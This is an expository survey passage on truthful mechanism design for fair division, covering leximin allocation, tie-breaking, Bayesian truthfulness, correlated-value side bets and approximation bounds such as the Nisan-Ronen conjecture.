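The proof that members can't gain by lying uses chains. Suppose a member gets $k$ goods they like by reporting honestly and more than $k$ by lying.

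1. In the honest allocation, take the liar and everyone who has fewer goods than the liar, then add everyone to whom a chain leads from any of these members. Call them the circle. The circle holds every good that anyone in it likes, because a chain leads to whoever holds such a good.
2. Nobody in the circle has more than $k+1$ goods, and only members ahead of the liar in the order can have $k+1$. Otherwise the planner could have passed a good along a chain to reach a better allocation, or an equally good one that favours an earlier member.
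3. After the lie, the liar has more of the goods that the circle likes, so someone else in the circle must have fewer than before. Halpern and colleagues show that a chain in the new allocation leads from one such person, the victim, to the liar.
4. The victim now has at most $k$ goods and the liar has at least $k+1$. If the gap is two or more, the planner could have passed a good from the liar to the victim and improved the allocation.
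5. If the gap is one, the victim had $k+1$ goods before the lie and so comes ahead of the liar in the order. Passing a good to the victim gives an equally good allocation that favours the earlier member, so the planner would have chosen that one.

Step 4 requires the planner to count every good the liar holds, but the planner doesn't count leftovers, because the liar has not reported liking them. Step 5 requires the order to be the same before and after the lie, and in the three-good example the lie changes it. If several members lie together and all gain, the same argument applies to the one who had the fewest goods under honest reports, or the earliest of these in the order if there is a tie.

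Babaioff and colleagues discovered the same rule independently and proved that it is truthful by comparing reports instead of allocations. Their proof rests on two properties:

- If a report wins certain goods, a member who reports liking only those goods, or only some of them, wins exactly what they report.
- Reporting more goods never reduces the number a member wins.

Suppose an agent lies and wins $m$ goods they really like, and perhaps some they don't. By the first property, they would also win those $m$ goods by reporting only them. If they then add the other goods they like, the report is honest, and by the second property they still win at least $m$ goods.

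Each of the two examples breaks one of these properties. When leftovers go to member 1, the liar gets $g_1$ and $g_2$, but would get only $g_2$ by reporting exactly those two goods. When ties favour the shorter report, a member gets two goods by reporting just those two, but only one by reporting all three.

### Equal workloads and one private cost

A tie-break also completes the proof for Mu'alem and Schapira's internet routing problem, where the planner minimises the heaviest workload and each network has one private cost per packet. Payments can make such a rule truthful if reporting a higher cost never makes a network carry more packets, which is what weak monotonicity requires here.

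By the earlier proof, a network can get more packets by raising its reported cost only if another network has the heaviest workload and the old and new routes tie at both the old and new costs. The planner would then have to choose the old routes at the old cost and the new routes at the new cost, which is impossible if it breaks ties by a fixed order.

Mu'alem and Schapira order the routes by packet counts. For each choice of routes, the planner lists how many packets each network carries, largest first. The planner picks the routes whose list has the smaller number at the first place where the lists differ. An order fixed in advance settles any remaining ties. Neither step uses the reported costs.

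A planner who used reported costs to break ties could undo the result. Suppose that one network has a workload of 10 whichever routes the planner chooses. Two others have smaller workloads, and one of them must carry 1 packet and the other 3. The planner rewards low costs by giving the lighter load to whichever of the two reports the lower cost. Suppose one of them reports 1.5. The other then carries 1 packet if it reports a cost of 1, and 3 packets if it reports 2.

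Let $t$ be the extra payment for carrying 3 packets instead of 1. A network with a true cost of 1 per packet will overstate its cost unless $t$ is at most 2, and a network with a true cost of 2 will understate its cost unless $t$ is at least 4. No payment meets both conditions, even though the planner always minimises the heaviest workload.

The fixed order works because ties were the only obstacle to truthfulness. By contrast, Mu'alem and Schapira prove that if a network's cost per packet depends on which neighbour it sends the packet to, no truthful rule always minimises the heaviest workload, however the planner breaks ties.

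### A group of one who doesn't mind

A max-min rule for a group of one is truthful because it picks that person's favourite outcome. If the person has several favourites, however, breaking the tie with other people's reports can give them a reason to lie. Suppose Pia is the only member of the group, and she values outcomes A and B at 10 and C at 0. The planner chooses between A and B by applying the max-min rule to Quinn and Rosa, who have the same values as members 1 and 2 in the earlier counterexample. Quinn values A at 4 and B at 10, and Rosa values them at 5 and 3. The planner chooses A if Quinn is honest, but Quinn can get B by reporting 1 for A and 2 for B. As in the earlier counterexample, payments can't prevent the lie.

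Having people choose in a fixed order avoids this. Pia's report narrows the outcomes to A and B, and Rosa's narrows them to A, which leaves Quinn nothing to choose. Nobody's report affects the outcomes they can choose from, so nobody can gain by misreporting their favourites. If Quinn came before Rosa, the planner would choose B, and Rosa could not change that by lying.

A chooser in a sequence can still help another by lying. If Rosa comes before Quinn, Pia could claim to like only B. Pia would lose nothing and Quinn would gain 6, so the sequence is not group-truthful in the strong sense. It is group-truthful in the weak sense, because the earliest liar in any group chooses from the same outcomes as before and so cannot gain.

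### Favours, near-ties and unequal claims

Leximin with a fixed order fails the strong version too, even with binary values. Suppose member 1 likes $g_1$ and $g_2$, member 2 likes only $g_1$, and member 3 likes only $g_2$. Only two of them can have a good. The order puts member 1 first and member 2 second, so member 1 gets $g_2$ and member 2 gets $g_1$. If member 1 hides their liking for $g_2$, it goes to member 3, and member 1 gets $g_1$ ahead of member 2. Member 1 still has one good, but member 3 has gained one and member 2 has lost theirs.

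The planner can discourage the favour by drawing the order at random. Each of the three members has a 2/3 chance of a good if everyone is honest, but member 1's chance falls to 1/2 if they hide $g_2$. Babaioff and colleagues show that with a random order, honesty remains a best choice whichever order comes up, and that before the draw nobody would prefer another member's prospects.

Halpern and colleagues use a different lottery. They compute the leximin solution as if the goods were divisible, then randomly choose a leximin allocation of whole goods so that each member's chance of getting each good equals their share of it in the divisible solution. This lottery is group-truthful if members care about expected values. Babaioff and colleagues credit Haris Aziz with observing that setting the chances this way is truthful even in the strong group sense.

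No tie-break can help when outcomes almost tie. Suppose the goods a member likes are worth slightly different amounts, all between 1 and $1+\epsilon$. If the planner rounded them all down to 1 and used the fixed order, a liar could gain at most a factor of $1+\epsilon$. But Babaioff and colleagues prove that a rule without lotteries can't be exactly truthful, even for two members and three goods, if it always gives out every good that somebody likes and gives at least one good to anyone who likes two.

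The remedy is to set aside one or two goods at random. The planner divides the rest using a random order, then allocates the goods set aside in the reverse order. A member who hides their liking for one good, hoping for a nicer one, may miss the first if the planner has set it aside. A member who claims an unwanted good may receive it and lose their place in the queue for the other good set aside. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, the chance of a slightly better good is not worth the risk of losing a whole one.

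The fixed order also extends to members who can use only some combinations of goods, such as a student who may work at most two shifts a week and gets nothing from a third. With *matroid-rank* values, an extra good is always worth 0 or 1, and it never becomes worth more as the member gets other goods. Babaioff and colleagues prove that under their rule, no member with such values can gain by misreporting alone. Barman and Verma (2022), in *Truthful and Fair Mechanisms for Matroid-Rank Valuations*, prove that no group of such members can misreport in a way that benefits all of them. They add that no efficient rule without lotteries meets the strong version of this group guarantee for these values.

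Suppose member 1 likes only $g_1$ and $g_2$, and member 2 can use one of those two and any two of four other goods. Leximin gives each member two goods. Member 2 could have secured three, their maximin share, by dividing the six goods into two equal bundles. Giving member 1 one good and member 2 three would meet both members' maximin shares. But Barman and Verma also prove that, for this class of values, no truthful and efficient rule always meets both shares if renaming the goods must leave everyone's value unchanged.

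Members may also have unequal claims. A larger school might deserve more equipment than a smaller one, for example. Suksompong and Teh (2023), in *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations*, consider a planner who maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\, f(v_i),$$

where $w_i$ is member $i$'s entitlement, $v_i$ is the value they receive, and $f$ is an increasing function whose steps never get larger. They prove that for any such function the rule is group-truthful if the planner breaks ties in a fixed order and gives nobody a good that adds nothing to their bundle.

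With equal weights and steps that get strictly smaller, all these functions lead to leximin. With unequal weights they can disagree. Suppose two members each like both of two goods, and member 2 has three times the entitlement of member 1. If $f$ is the logarithm, the planner maximises a weighted product, and each member gets one good because the planner first maximises the number of members who get something. If $f(k) = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$, member 2 gets both goods, because that scores $3 \times 1.5 = 4.5$, while one good each scores $1 + 3 = 4$. Both rules are truthful, so the planner must choose between them on fairness.

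### Five properties that leave only leximin

These results show that leximin can be truthful with binary values, but other truthful rules might be just as attractive. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations: Characterizations* (Brandl, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) proves that, for any number of members, a rule with five particular properties must choose a leximin allocation. All five are necessary, because for each one the paper constructs a rule for two members that has the other four but does not always choose a leximin allocation.

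| Property | What it requires | A rule that has only the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness up to one good | Removing some one good from another member's bundle is enough to end any envy of it | Member 1 gets every good that both members like |
| Truthfulness | No false report wins a member more goods they like | Leximin, except in certain problems with five goods, where member 1 gets four and member 2 gets one |
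| Neutrality | Renaming the goods changes nobody's value | Leximin, except that with two goods member 1 gets both if member 2 likes only the one labelled 2 |
| Minimal completeness | The planner gives out every good that somebody likes, and no others | Leximin, except that the planner discards the good if there is only one |
| Invariance | If a member stops reporting a good they did not get, the allocation stays the same | Leximin, except that if there is only one good and only member 1 likes it, member 2 gets it |

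An example with two goods shows how the properties work together. Suppose member 1 likes both goods, member 2 likes only $g_2$, and a rule gives both goods to member 1. Now suppose member 2 also likes $g_1$.

- If member 2 now got $g_2$, the rule would not be truthful, because when they liked only $g_2$ they could have won it by claiming to like both.
- If member 2 now got only $g_1$, then by invariance they would still get it after dropping $g_2$ from their report. But a member 2 who likes only $g_1$ is in the same position as one who likes only $g_2$, apart from the names of the goods. By neutrality they should get nothing.

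So member 2 still gets nothing, and by minimal completeness both goods go to member 1. Member 2 likes both goods and would envy member 1 even if one were removed, so the rule is not envy-free up to one good. Brandl and colleagues use a longer version of this argument to rule out every allocation that is not leximin.

Their theorem leaves some freedom in breaking ties. With two members, a tie arises only when the number of liked goods, meaning goods that somebody likes, is odd. The planner must favour the same member in all tied problems with the same total number of goods and the same number of liked goods. But the planner may favour member 1 when three goods out of six are liked and member 2 when five are. The fixed order is therefore sufficient for truthfulness but not necessary.

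Reports affect the number of goods that at least one member is reported to like, but with two members this does not make lying worthwhile. A member can change that number only by claiming a good that nobody wants or by hiding one that nobody else likes. In the first case an unwanted good takes up part of their share, and in the second they lose a good that was certain to be theirs. Either way, they lose at least as much as they would gain by winning the tie. If ties instead favour the shorter report, member 2 wins the tie by hiding a good that member 1 would have received anyway.

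## Independence: what a report must not influence, and what changes when values are random

A tie-break that depends on the reports gives members a reason to lie, and so can any other step that a report affects, such as deciding who belongs to the group or what baseline to subtract. The planner can avoid this by making those decisions independent of the member's own report. Independence has a different meaning in statistics, where two members' values are independent if knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. Statistical independence matters when the planner requires only that honesty be best on average, and it makes the planner's task harder.

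### Reports that change the group or the baseline

A planner divides an hour on a machine equally among the people who value the whole hour at 1 or more. Three people apply, and they value the hour at 2, 1 and 0.9. If all three report honestly, the first two get half an hour each. If the third reports 1, everyone gets 20 minutes, and the third gains time worth 0.3.

Charging everyone who takes part 1 per hour can prevent this lie, because the third person would pay 1/3 for time worth 0.3. The charge works because the threshold lets in people with high values, who would pay the most to get in. If the planner instead reserved the hour for people who value it at 1 or less, someone with a value of 2 could report 1. Any fee high enough to deter that person would also deter the people the planner meant to include.

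Baselines raise a similar problem. Two members divide 10 in money so as to equalise their gains over an outside option that each of them declares. Both really have an outside option of 0, so honest reports give them 5 each. If the first declares 4, the planner sets aside 4 and splits the remaining 6, and the first member gets 7. In a group of $n$ members who declare $r_1, \dots, r_n$, member $i$ gets

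$$r_i + \frac{10 - \sum_j r_j}{n},$$

so each extra unit declared brings in $1 - 1/n$. That is half a unit in a group of two and 0.9 in a group of ten.

If both members declare 4, each gets 5 again. If both declare 6, their reported outside options add up to 12, and the planner concludes that no split could make them both better off. They may then lose the whole 10.

A truthful planner cannot adjust the split to a private outside option. Someone with an outside option of 0 wants more money just as much as someone with an outside option of 4, so the planner has to offer them the same amount and let them take it or leave it. A member whose outside option is 6 would then reject an offer of 5, even though a split of 8 and 2 would leave both members better off by 2.

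### Choosing from a menu

These examples are instances of one condition, which covers every truthful rule. Hold the other members' reports fixed. They must determine a menu $M_i(v_{-i})$ of outcomes that member $i$ can bring about, and a price $p_i(a, v_{-i})$ for each outcome $a$ on it. The member's own report may only select the item that is best for the member according to that report:

$$f(v) \in \arg\max_{a \in M_i(v_{-i})} \bigl(v_i(a) - p_i(a, v_{-i})\bigr).$$

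If a rule has this form for every member, nobody can gain by lying, because an honest report already gets each member their best item. Otherwise, someone has a reason to lie, because either two of their reports lead to the same outcome at different prices, or an honest report sometimes gets them a worse item than another report would.

The group, the baseline, the weights and the tie-breaking order may therefore depend on other people's reports. In the admission-charge example, the third applicant's menu is nothing at no charge or 20 minutes for 1/3. Under the uniform rule, the others' reports left the third member a range of 3 to 4 units, and the planner picked the amount in that range closest to the member's ideal. The self-declared baseline fails the test because declaring 4 instead of 0 changes how much money comes with the same deal.

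Fixing the group and the baseline in advance is not enough to remove the incentive to misreport. In the original example with values of 2 and 1, the planner fixes both but does not give members their favourite share from the menu.

Without payments, this condition leaves very few possible rules for two members. *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* uses a 2017 result by Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues for members who add up the values of separate goods. Under that result, every truthful rule without lotteries divides the goods into parts and treats each part in one of two ways. In a *picking* part, one member chooses a favourite bundle from a fixed list and the other gets the rest. In an *exchange* part, each member starts with a fixed bundle, and they swap only if both prefer to. Neither method compares the sizes of the two members' gains, so the planner can't use either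 to find out who is worse off.

### Honest on average

Strict truthfulness protects the planner even from a member who knows everyone else's report. Members rarely know that much, so economists also study a weaker requirement. A rule is *Bayesian truthful* if honesty is best on average over the other members' values, which follow known probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v_{-i}}\bigl[v_i(f(v_i, v_{-i})) - p_i(v_i, v_{-i})\bigr] \ge \mathbb{E}_{v_{-i}}\bigl[v_i(f(v_i', v_{-i})) - p_i(v_i', v_{-i})\bigr].$$

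Bayesian truthfulness assumes the members know the probabilities, expect the others to be honest, and are *risk-neutral*, meaning they care only about the average result. Strict truthfulness needs none of these assumptions, because it compares honesty with lying separately for each possible set of reports. A strictly truthful rule is therefore Bayesian truthful whatever the probabilities are.

The example of the two members who share an hour can show how much the weaker requirement helps. Suppose each member values the whole hour at 1 or 2, with equal probability and independently of the other.

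| Values | Max-min shares | Smallest value under max-min | Smallest value under an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 17/24 | 5/8 |

A member who reports 1 gets half or two thirds of the hour, 7/12 on average. A member who reports 2 gets a third or a half, 5/12 on average. Reporting 1 therefore brings an extra sixth of an hour on average, just as it did when the other member reported 1. The charge for reporting 1 would again have to be at least 1/3 to deter a member whose true value is 2, and at most 1/6 for a member whose true value is 1 to report truthfully, so no payments make the max-min rule even Bayesian truthful here.

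How well can a Bayesian truthful rule do? We need to consider only rules that treat the two members alike, because averaging a rule with its mirror image never lowers the expected smallest value. Let $s$ be each member's share when both report 1, and let $\ell$ be the share of a member who reports 1 when the other reports 2. The other then gets at most $1-\ell$, and two members who both report 2 get at most 1/2 each. A higher report must not reduce a member's expected share, so

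$$\frac{s + \ell}{2} \le \frac{(1-\ell) + 1/2}{2}, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad s + 2\ell \le \frac{3}{2}.$$

The smallest value is $s$ when both values are 1, at most $\ell$ in each of the two mixed cases, and at most 1 when both values are 2. Its average is therefore at most

$$\frac{s + 2\ell + 1}{4} \le \frac{5}{8}.$$

An equal split reaches 5/8 without asking for reports, so the best Bayesian truthful rule does no better here than a strictly truthful one. If the planner could see the values, it could reach 17/24. Private information lowers this by 1/12, or about 12 per cent.

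The planner can also reach 5/8 wastefully, by using the max-min shares when the reports differ and leaving two thirds of the hour idle when both members report 1. Each member then expects 5/12 of the hour whatever they report. The group's loss when both values are low cancels its gain when the values differ.

All these figures measure gross value. In terms of net surplus, the max-min rule happens to be truthful in this example, because a member with value 2 gets a surplus of 1 after either report. If values between 1 and 2 were also possible, a member could again gain by understating their value.

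### Computing the best Bayesian truthful rule

Larger problems have no such short proof, but a planner can compute a good rule. Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg, in *Understanding Incentives*, turn the search for a Bayesian truthful rule into an optimisation problem in which everyone's values are public. They assume that each member has a finite number of possible *types* (complete lists of values), that the planner knows the probabilities of these types, and that different members' types are independent. One member's values for different goods may be correlated. Members are risk-neutral and can pay, and nobody expects to lose by taking part.

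The method has three steps:

1. Describe a rule only by its averages. For each member, list the average value that each type would get from each possible report, the average price of each report, and the expected smallest value in the group. Truthfulness then becomes a list of linear inequalities between these numbers.
2. Find out which lists of averages a real rule could produce. To do this, solve the ordinary max-min problem many times with an extra term, a reward or penalty for giving particular goods to members with particular reports.
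3. Choose at random among the resulting solutions, with probabilities that produce the best list of averages found.

The extra term corrects for the incentive to misreport. In the running example, the planner can score each division by its smallest value, plus 1/2 for each hour given to a member who reports 2, minus 1/2 for each hour given to a member who reports 1. When one member reports 1 and the other 2, the max-min division scores $2/3 + 1/6 - 1/3 = 1/2$, and an equal split also scores $1/2 + 1/4 - 1/4 = 1/2$. The extra term cancels the advantage of favouring the member with the lower report, so the planner can choose a division that satisfies the truthfulness constraint.

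Cai and colleagues cite a proof that, even when values are random, no efficient general method can turn an algorithm for a non-linear objective into a truthful rule for that same objective without losing a large factor. An efficient general method therefore has to modify the objective to avoid that loss.

The guarantee for max-min fairness applies when a member's value for several goods is the sum of their values for each one, and fairness is measured by each member's expected value before the lottery. If the planner can efficiently find the allowed assignment with the largest total weight, as when matching people to rooms, the computed rule comes within any chosen margin $\epsilon$ of the best Bayesian truthful rule. If the planner can only find an assignment with a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest weight, the rule achieves about that fraction of what the best rule does. The rule is also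 only approximately truthful, because with values between 0 and 1, a member might gain up to $\epsilon$ on average by lying.

The computing time grows with the number of types. A member who values each of ten goods at 1 or 2 has 1,024 types, and with twenty goods the number is more than a million.

With indivisible goods, the problem is harder if the smallest value has to be large after the lottery, because the extra term can make even approximation hard. Suppose a planner cannot efficiently tell whether the best smallest value is 2 or 1. An algorithm that guarantees half the optimum need not tell the cases apart. But if the extra term subtracts 1 from both, the best scores are 1 and 0, and any algorithm that guarantees a positive fraction of the optimum has to distinguish them.

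Daskalakis and Weinberg, in *Bayesian Truthful Mechanisms for Job Scheduling from Bi-criterion Approximation Algorithms*, get around this by relaxing the standard the algorithm must meet. The planner may multiply the smallest value, but not the extra term, by a factor $\beta$ before comparing the score with the optimum. If an algorithm meets the relaxed standard with $\beta = 3$, the resulting rule achieves about a third of what the best Bayesian truthful rule would.

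For $k$ members and $m$ goods, they achieve a factor of $m - k + 1$ or roughly $\sqrt{k}$ up to logarithmic terms, whichever is smaller. With ten members and twelve goods, the first factor is 3. They adapt ordinary algorithms and keep the same factors, so the guarantee is no weaker when the values are hidden from the planner.

Both guarantees compare the computed rule with the best Bayesian truthful rule, not with the best allocation. In the running example, a rule that reached 5/8 would count as optimal, although the best allocations average 17/24. Daskalakis and Weinberg's positive result is therefore compatible with the proof that, when no probabilities are given, no truthful rule without lotteries can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best allocation. They state that they do not study the gap between the two benchmarks.

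### Correlated values and side bets

Now suppose the two members' values match 80 per cent of the time, with 1 and 2 still equally likely for each. A member with a value of 1 then believes the other's value is probably 1, while a member with a value of 2 believes it is probably 2. The planner can use this difference in beliefs to detect misreports.

Suppose a member who reports 1 must also accept a bet. The member wins 1/9 if the other also reports 1 and loses 4/9 if the other reports 2. For an honest member the bet is fair, because $0.8 \times 1/9 = 0.2 \times 4/9$. Someone with a value of 2 who reports 1 wins 20 per cent of the time and loses 1/3 on average, which equals the value of the extra time. Lying therefore gains nothing, so the planner can use the max-min shares. The expected smallest value is 11/15, the same as if the planner could see the values.

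Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean introduced this idea in two papers on auctions in 1985 and 1988. Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues explain the auction version in *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014). The seller first holds a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidders have no reason to misreport their values. Each bidder also takes part in a lottery whose outcome depends only on the other bids, so it does not change the bidder's incentives. The seller sets the lottery so that its average cost equals the bidder's average profit from the auction, whatever the bidder's value is. The seller then collects the entire surplus, and the bidders expect to gain nothing.

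The seller can do this if the beliefs each bidder would hold at different values are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. The max-min rule, however, is not truthful to begin with, so a max-min planner needs a bet that depends on the member's own report, as in the example, and penalises false reports.

A belief that is an average of other beliefs would also be a problem here. If members with a value of 1.5 held a belief halfway between those of the other two types, a bet that was fair to them could not be a losing bet for both of the others. *Convex independence* rules out such cases, and according to *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018), almost all patterns of belief satisfy it when there are finitely many types. With infinitely many types, according to *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019), Preston McAfee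 and Philip Reny showed that a seller can still leave each buyer with as little surplus as the seller likes under a similar condition.

The stakes depend on how strong the correlation is.

| Chance that the two values match | Win if the other also reports 1 | Loss if the other reports 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 51% | 8.17 | 8.50 |
| 50% | no bet works | no bet works |

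At 60 per cent, an honest member who loses the bet gets two thirds of an hour, worth 0.67 to them, and pays 1. At 51 per cent, the same member pays 8.50, though nobody values the hour at more than 2. A member who dislikes risk would refuse such a bet, and one with little cash could not pay.

The planner also has to know the probabilities. If the planner sets the stakes for an 80 per cent match and the true figure is 60 per cent, a member with a value of 2 gains 1/3 by reporting 1 and loses only 2/9 on the bet, so lying is worthwhile again. An honest member with a value of 1 now loses 1/9 on average. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* finds that a seller can no longer extract the full surplus once members' beliefs are uncertain enough. If people with different values may hold the same belief about the others, no bet can tell them apart.

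Fu and colleagues show that past data can partly replace exact knowledge of the distribution. They consider a seller who knows only that the true distribution is one of a finite list. The bets can depend on past observations as well as on the other bids. The seller need not tell similar distributions apart, which may take an enormous number of observations. If no distribution on the list is a weighted combination of the others, a single observation is enough to extract the full surplus, whichever distribution is true.

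Somebody must also take the other side of the bets, and two members cannot do this for each other in the running example. If the member who reports 1 pays $t$ to the one who reports 2, then reporting 1 instead of 2 costs a member $t$ whatever the other reports. However strong the correlation is, $t$ would have to be at least 1/3 and at most 1/6, as before, which is impossible.

In larger groups, a third member can take the other side of a bet between two others without being able to influence it. In *Correlation, independence, and Bayesian incentives*, d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet identify a condition on members' beliefs that is necessary and sufficient for payments within the group to make every decision rule, including the max-min rule, Bayesian truthful. With three or more members, almost all correlated distributions satisfy this condition. *Mechanism Design for Fair Allocation*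 (2015) applies a similar condition to fair allocation, using taxes to keep members honest on average.

### Random values without payments

When members cannot pay, correlation between their values no longer solves the planner's problem. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) considers members with preferences over a common list of alternatives, such as sites for a public building, and judges efficiency before members know their own values. It proves that only a dictatorship is both efficient in this sense and Bayesian truthful, whatever the pattern of correlation. A leximin planner who compared members' expected values at that stage would always choose an efficient rule, so some member could gain by lying unless the rule was a dictatorship.

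When members care only about their own goods, truthful rules can achieve more, but they still cannot maximise exactly. Gkatzelis, Psomas and colleagues (2023), in *Getting More by Knowing Less*, prove that no rule is Bayesian truthful if it always maximises the sum, the product or the leximin ranking of members' values. Their proof uses only two members and two goods, with each member's two values adding up to 1 and the value of the first good drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

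All these rules give the first good to whoever reports the higher value for it, and the second good to the other member. A member who reports $b$ for the first good therefore wins it with probability $b$. If its true value is $x$, the member expects

$$xb + (1-x)(1-b).$$

This rises with $b$ whenever $x$ is above 1/2, so the member does best by reporting 1. With $x = 0.6$, an honest report gives the member 0.52 on average, and reporting 1 gives 0.6. If payments were allowed, the planner could prevent this misreport by charging for the more popular good, because here a stronger preference for a good makes a member more likely to get it.

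Rules that aim for less than max-min fairness do better, but a member can still gain by not picking their favourite good first. In a *round robin*, members take turns to pick one good each. Suppose there are two members, and the first values goods A, B and C at 10, 9 and 1 and knows that the second prefers B, then C, then A. If the first member takes A, the second takes B, and the first ends up with A and C, worth 11. If the first member takes B, the second takes C, and the first ends up with A and B, worth 19.

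A first member who considers every ranking equally likely should take A. The second member will take either of the two remaining goods with probability 1/2, so starting with A is worth $10 + (9+1)/2 = 15$ on average, and starting with B is worth $9 + (10+1)/2 = 14.5$. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that a round robin in which members may pass is Bayesian truthful whenever every ranking of the goods is equally likely. In that case, a member's chance of getting a good depends only on its place in the member's list, and is never higher for a good further down the list. The allocation is also envy-free up to one good, which no strictly truthful rule without lotteries can guarantee, even for two members.

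They obtain a similar result for a divisible resource such as a cake, when members value its parts differently. The first member starts with the whole cake. When the $i$-th member arrives, each earlier member cuts their holding into $i$ pieces that are equal in size and, by their own report, equal in value, and the newcomer takes a favourite piece from each. Once all $n$ members have arrived, each has at least $1/n$ of the cake by their own valuation. If the newcomer is equally likely to prefer any of the equal-sized pieces, an earlier member gains nothing on average by cutting dishonestly, because the expected fraction of value they keep is the same however they cut.

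With many goods, a Bayesian truthful rule can come close to max-min without payments. *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* assumes that members' values for the goods are all independent draws from one distribution, which the planner does not need to know. The planner ranks the goods for each member by reported value and gives each good to the member who ranks it highest, breaking ties in a fixed order. With two members and ten goods, the member who wins ties gets their top choice for certain, their second choice with probability 0.9, and so on down the list. It is therefore best to list the goods in their true order.

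As the number of goods grows, this rule achieves almost the largest possible total value. The members are statistically alike, so each also gets an almost equal share of that total. The smallest value cannot exceed the average, so it is also close to its maximum. By contrast, *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* constructs a distribution for which no strictly truthful rule for two members has an expected total above about 85 per cent of the largest total.

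The ranking rule keeps members honest only while they know little about one another. If the member who wins ties learns that the other member ranks some good last, the tie-winner can rank it last too and still get it, which lets them move other goods up their own list.

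## Approximation bounds: how much fairness truthful rules can keep

The ranking rule comes close to max-min fairness when values are random and there are many goods. A planner who doesn't know the probabilities needs a guarantee that holds for any values, usually measured by the *approximation ratio*. When members share costs, this ratio is the largest cost the rule imposes on anyone divided by the largest cost under the best possible outcome, in the worst case over all the costs members might have.

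A ratio of 2 means that the worst-off member never bears more than twice the necessary cost. A lower bound of 2 means that every truthful rule does that badly, or almost that badly, for some costs. The planner can't tell from the bound how common those costs are, and they may differ from rule to rule.

### Minimising the total cost instead

A planner who can use payments can always achieve a ratio of $n$, the number of members, by choosing the outcome with the lowest total cost. This rule is truthful with the payments given earlier for affine maximisers. Mu'alem and Schapira give a short proof of the ratio. Let $a$ be the outcome with the lowest total cost and $b$ the outcome that minimises the largest cost to any member.

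1. $\max_i c_i(a) \le \sum_i c_i(a)$, because no cost is negative.
2. $\sum_i c_i(a) \le \sum_i c_i(b)$, because $a$ has the lowest total.
3. $\sum_i c_i(b) \le n \max_i c_i(b)$, because none of the $n$ costs is above the largest.

The same argument does not work for values. It works for costs because a low total cost keeps each person's cost low, but the total value can be high even when somebody gets nothing.

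The ratio of $n$ can occur even in small problems. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have three chores to do. Ann takes 59 minutes for each chore, and the others take 60. Minimising the total time gives all three chores to Ann, who works 177 minutes, although nobody would work more than 60 if they did one each.

But the ratio ignores payments. If a minute of work costs everyone 1, the usual payment to Ann is 180, which is what the chores would have cost the others without her. Ann, who has the largest gross cost, ends up with a net surplus of 3, while Ben and Cara end up with 0.

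### Paths and trees

For some problems, no better truthful rule exists. Leucci, Mamageishvili and Penna (2017), in *No truthful mechanism can be better than n approximate*, consider a planner who needs a path between two points in a network. Each link belongs to a member, who alone knows its cost, and the planner wants to minimise the largest cost that any member bears.

Suppose the path has many stages, and at each stage the planner chooses among $n$ routes, one for each member. A member's own route costs that member 1 and uses one link belonging to each of the others, at almost no cost to them. Any truthful rule must choose one route per stage, so some member, say Ann, has her own route chosen in at least $1/n$ of the stages. Let $k$ be the number of these stages.

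1. Make all of Ben's links on the chosen path almost free, and all his other links slightly more expensive. By weak monotonicity, the planner must still choose the same links of Ben's. Every route contains exactly one of Ben's links, so the whole path stays the same.
2. Do the same for everyone else except Ann. The path still does not change, so Ann bears a cost of $k$ and the others bear almost nothing.
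3. The planner could instead have spread Ann's $k$ stages evenly over all $n$ members, at a cost of about $k/n$ each.

With three members and 300 stages for Ann, her cost is 300 when 100 was possible. Leucci and colleagues prove the same bound for a planner who must choose links so that one starting point can reach every other point in the network. Both bounds hold however much computing time the planner has.

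### The Nisan-Ronen conjecture

In 1999, Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen studied a planner who assigns tasks to $n$ machines and wants the last machine to finish as early as possible. Only a machine's owner knows how long it would take on each task. Giving each task to its fastest machine minimises total time, but the last machine can then take up to $n$ times as long to finish as it would under the best assignment. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no truthful rule without lotteries could guarantee a better ratio.

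The proof for paths does not carry over to this problem, because even if one machine's tasks stay the same, the remaining tasks can still move among the other machines. Over two decades, researchers raised the lower bound from 2 to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and 3, and then to a bound that grows with the square root of $n$. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) showed that $n$ is the best possible ratio.

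The proof uses tasks that only two machines can do at a reasonable speed. If all other reports stay fixed, each of the two machines gets the task when it reports a time below some threshold. Suppose machine 1 shares one such task with each of the other $n-1$ machines, and each of those would need an hour for it. Suppose also that machine 1's thresholds average one hour, and that it gets all the tasks when it reports times just below all the thresholds at once. It then works for about $n-1$ hours, although the other machines could have finished those tasks in one. Adding a one-hour task that only machine 1 can do raises its load to about $n$ hours, while the best schedule still takes one.

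A rule can't avoid this by keeping all the thresholds low. If it gives a task to machine A only when A is at least twice as fast as machine B, then B gets the task whenever B takes less than twice as long as A. When the other machine needs an hour, A's threshold is half an hour and B's is two hours, so the average threshold is more than an hour.

It is harder to show that machine 1 keeps all its tasks at once, because changing its time for one task can move the threshold for another. Christodoulou and colleagues let machine 1 share many tasks with each rival, and prove that the planner's rule must then behave as required on some choice of one task per rival.

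### Lotteries and ordinary cases

Randomisation can reduce this loss. For two machines, Nisan and Ronen toss a coin for each task to choose which machine to favour. The favoured machine gets the task unless it is more than a third slower than the other. This lowers the ratio from 2 to 7/4, where the ratio now compares the average finishing time over the coin tosses with the best possible finishing time.

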